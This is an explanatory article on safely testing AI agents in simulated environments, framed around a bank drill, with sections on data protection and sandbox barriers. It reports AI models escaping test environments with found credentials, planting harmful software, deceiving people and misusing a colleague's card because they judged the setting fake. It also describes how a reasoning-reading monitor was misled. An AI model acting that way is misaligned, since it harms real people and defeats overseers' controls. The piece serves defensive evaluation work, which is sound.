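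These experiments have their own weaknesses. Another model simulated the results of the later actions, language models graded many of the outcomes, and the edited records still contained the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more of it. Anthropic's researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. However that question is settled, the bank should not rely on the agent to notice a mistake in the test environment.

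The operational explanation is still partly right. Anthropic still thinks none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. A wrong setting left the connection open, which made the harm possible, and the models' behaviour then led to an attack that lasted for hours.

Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff. The agreement's first term was eight weeks, but METR does not seem to have published its findings by early December. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents routinely and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones.

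### Telling an agent that nothing is real

Organisers have a reason to tell staff that an exercise is not real, since someone might otherwise call the police about an invented robbery. Telling an AI agent the same thing can remove the caution that the exercise is supposed to measure.

The clearest evidence comes from the research model, which had stopped after recognising a real company. When the researchers replayed that moment without changes, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original outcome was partly luck. They then wrote the opening of the model's next piece of reasoning themselves. The model never backed off when this opening described the internet as simulated, always backed off when it described the situation as real, and backed off in 14% of attempts when it was neutral.

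Training may encourage models to assume that they are in a simulation, because many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations and the assumption is usually right there. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was fake. In one example, it decided to pay for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a test environment anyway. The share is tiny, but a bank would not want its assistant to reason this way about a customer's account.

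If the bank tells its assistant that all the customers in a drill are fictional, the assistant may behave more carelessly than it would on a live service, and the bank might withdraw a sound assistant as a result. It is more dangerous if the statement is wrong because somebody has left a real account or payment connection in the copy. The assistant would then be least careful where a mistake would cost a customer money.

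To avoid part of this problem, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that testers write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the barrier fails, whereas a false statement about access would give the agent a reason to misread what it sees. The bank could likewise tell its assistant which accounts and tools it may use, without mentioning whether the customers exist.

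However, an instruction can lose its effect over a long task. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of cases if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. In a drill lasting several hours, a rule given at the start may have little influence later.

### Repeating the incidents in a real simulation

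Anthropic later built a version of the exercise with a fake internet. The model could solve the task only by going outside the permitted systems, and an automated auditor simulated its surroundings. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or planting harmful software, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

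Anthropic questions how far these rates apply to the real world. The auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. In every harmful run, the model had also written, correctly this time, that something about the situation was fake. If it noticed that the auditor's invented messages read like a language model's writing, its behaviour was somewhat more excusable. Nobody knows how often agents in ordinary use face an impossible task with unclear limits.

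The difference between Mythos 5 and its successors is probably more reliable than the rates themselves, because all three models faced the same kind of auditor. The difference also appeared in separate tests on ordinary programming and data work, where the task required the model to cross the boundary of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it about 60% of the time, Opus 5 tried 15% of the time, and Mythos 5.1 never tried. The problem therefore also occurs in agents whose job is not to attack anything, although Anthropic considers behaviour as serious as that in the incidents unlikely in ordinary use.

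Nothing in Anthropic's pre-release tests had indicated misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it has now added one. The new test is useful but limited, because a model that correctly recognises a simulation may behave differently from one that mistakes the real world for a simulation. OpenAI's replays avoid some of this problem by closely copying real conversations, but that creates a different danger.

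### Customers' data in the copy

A test copy can expose customers' data even if it never acts on a real system. Mirrored requests and replayed conversations contain whatever people typed, which at a bank may include account numbers, debts and why they urgently need money. This data passes through logs, grading programs and testers' screens, which are often less protected than the live system because people don't think of them as places where customer data is kept.

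Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company, copied the details of about a third of its private customers into a test database in April 2018 after a server fault. It fixed the fault but did not delete the copy. In September 2019, an ethical hacker told the company that he had gained access to personal data on about 322,000 people. Hungary's data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints (roughly €250,000). In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the same case that a company may copy customers' data to test a system and correct errors if this is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data, but may not keep the copy for longer than the tests and corrections require.

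Some tests do not need real data. In 2021, Norway's data protection authority fined the country's sports confederation 1.25 million kroner after a test of a cloud system left details of 3.2 million people exposed online for 87 days. The authority thought the confederation could have used invented data or far fewer real records.

Following that advice would sometimes remove the odd details that make mirrored traffic useful. But the bank could replace each name with one that is just as hard for the software to handle, and each account number with a false one in the same format. An automatic filter will miss some details in free text, such as a customer's statement that her brother has stolen her card, so the bank has to treat even the cleaned copy as confidential.

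Deleting copies early is simpler. If the bank in the earlier example, with 720,000 messages a day, keeps mirrored messages for 30 days, a thief could find 21.6 million of them. A two-day limit reduces this to 1.44 million. The engineers can then no longer go back to an old fault unless they keep the few conversations that revealed it.

### Barriers that do not depend on the prompt

Since the incidents, Anthropic has required outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced security safeguards to follow a set of practices that it also follows. By default, a cyber test runs in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model. The keys for that connection stay outside the environment, and the testers check the configuration before every evaluation. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, also warns against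 relying only on prompts or on the model's own safeguards.

The bank's network should therefore block every connection from the copy except those on a short list. The check should cover every machine in the copy, not only the one running the assistant. Anthropic's research model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack, so testing only the model's own machine could have made the environment look sealed.

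A check at the start also misses a connection that somebody opens later. The bank could run a small program on each machine that tries every minute to contact a harmless outside address and a dummy account on the real payment system. If either attempt succeeds, the program ends the exercise. This takes little effort and does not depend on anything the assistant says or does.

TSB's failure showed why a replica should use the live system's settings and not only its design documents, but those settings also contain the addresses and keys of real services. Mythos 5 got onto the internet with credentials it had found inside the exercise. The bank should replace every key with a fake one that works only in the copy. Where a test needs a real key, the Australian guidance recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke.

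Anthropic also wants testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the barrier beforehand, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second isolated environment. OpenAI's experience with Hugging Face is a good reason to do this, because even a correctly configured barrier can have an unknown flaw. A bank testing a simple assistant may not need to do this, but one testing an agent that can write and run programs probably does.

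The instructions should state which systems, accounts and actions are in scope. Anthropic also advises testers to confirm that each task has a solution. Organisers of a failure exercise often cannot do this, because the exercise is meant to take something away, but they can give the agent a permitted way to stop. When the research model's instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. The bank should also make sure that the stop command works, because the one the early Opus 4.6 tried to use did not. Adding a way to stop changes the exercise somewhat, so the live assistant should have the same option, such as handing the customer to a person.

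Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the exercise before harm occurs. The public registry removed Mythos 5's software in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic's new monitor therefore blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes similar changes, including real-time monitoring and tighter control of internet access. The institute had paused its riskiest cyber tests and was able to resume most of its evaluations by October.

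A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistake. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led it to treat the actions as allowed. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. The bank could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and stop the exercise if either raises an alarm. It should also rehearse the stop with the person who will be on duty, since under the Australian guidance operators should test their emergency shutdown.
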